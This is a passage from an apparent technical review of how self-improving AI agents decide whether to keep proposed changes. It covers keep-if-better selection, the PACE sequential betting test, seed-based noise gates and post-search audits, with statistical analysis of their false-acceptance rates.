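A keep-if-better loop makes a small comparison of this kind at every step. Zeng and colleagues used 100 written skills for an agent on Terminal-Bench to test how reliable such comparisons are. When they chose between two skills by a single attempt at a task, they picked the better one 49.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. In complete runs of two methods, the recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but careful re-evaluation of the same agents found changes of between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

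They conclude that good changes exist but selection fails to find them. The evidence that good changes exist is weaker than it looks. In another set of 100 skills, the best succeeded in 57.5 per cent of 160 attempts, 8.3 points above the average. If all the skills were equally good, the best of 100 could still lead by up to 9.9 points through luck alone. When the best skill is chosen for each task, a separate analysis that allows for luck shows a real advantage of about 3.4 points.

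ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces the keep-if-better rule with a statistical test that works like a series of bets:

1. The current version and the proposed one answer the same question. If both are right or both are wrong, the question does not count.
2. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and always bets half of it on the new version. If only the new version is right, the wealth grows by half. If only the current version is right, the wealth halves.
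3. As soon as the wealth reaches 20, the optimiser accepts the change. If the questions run out first, it rejects the change.

Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$. The new version needs ten wins if it loses once and eleven if it loses twice.

If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the average wealth never exceeds 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. In general, accepting the new version only when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the probability of a false acceptance at or below $\alpha$. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the optimiser checks the wealth, so the test can stop early. An ordinary significance test would lose its guarantee if somebody checked it after every question.

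ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models that rewrite their own instructions, using 40 questions to make the decisions and 120 others to check them. In one experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied at random. The table gives averages over three runs. A change counts as false if accuracy on the 120 questions did not rise.

| Model size | Changes kept, keep-if-better | Share false | Change in accuracy | Changes kept, PACE |
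|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

The keep-if-better rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless. The evidence that they did lasting harm is weaker, because the drop for the 1.5B model was smaller than the variation between runs, and the largest model showed no drop.

In another experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence that the model could remove. PACE accepted only this improvement. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence rather than from the betting, which mainly reduced the number of evaluations. When the harmful sentence was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the keep-if-better rule gained 18, although 17 per cent of the changes kept by that rule were false. This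 fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter acceptance rules did not improve whole runs.

PACE misses many real improvements. Suppose the two versions differ on ten of the 40 questions. To be accepted, the new version must win the first eight of those ten, which happens only 17 per cent of the time even if it wins each with probability 0.8. More questions do not help when the improvement is small. With bets of half the wealth, the wealth tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63 per cent of the questions on which the two differ. A version that is 2 points better and differs on 10 per cent of questions wins only 60 per cent of them, so PACE will usually reject it. Smaller bets would solve this but take longer.

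The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 useless changes at the 5 per cent level may accept up to five of them on average. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are a fair sample for the proposed change. When a run uses the same 40 questions throughout, later proposals can become fitted to them, and ZayxShawn treats the effect as an empirical question.

### Noise gates and audits after the search

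AutoScientists uses a simpler rule to decide when a new program replaces the current best one. Let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of a single program's score across seeds. The agents accept an improvement of more than $2\sigma$ immediately. For a smaller improvement, they train the program again with another seed and accept it only if both runs beat the current best. The system first estimates $\sigma$ from the differences within three such pairs of runs, and fixes the value after five pairs.

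This gate is lenient. If the new program is exactly as good as the current one and both have normally distributed noise, the agents accept it about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the gate. The second run does not help more because both runs are compared with the same stored score, which may be low by chance. The gate works better against harmful changes, lowering the acceptance rate for a program that is $2\sigma$ worse from 8 to about 2 per cent. The estimate of $\sigma$ is also rough, since with three pairs the true value could be almost four times as large.

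Many new systems have no such test. *ScienceClaw*, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduced for scientific agents, first checks that a repair works again on the task it came from. It then keeps any change that improves the score on separate validation tasks, however slightly.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, let an AI agent freely tune the training of spacecraft controllers and test the result afterwards. Their audit measures the variation between seeds, retrains the best configuration with new seeds, and removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which matter. Retraining with new seeds removes the selection bias from the chosen configuration's score, but it does not show whether the agent would find an equally good configuration in another search. Ranking two such agents would still require several complete searches by each.
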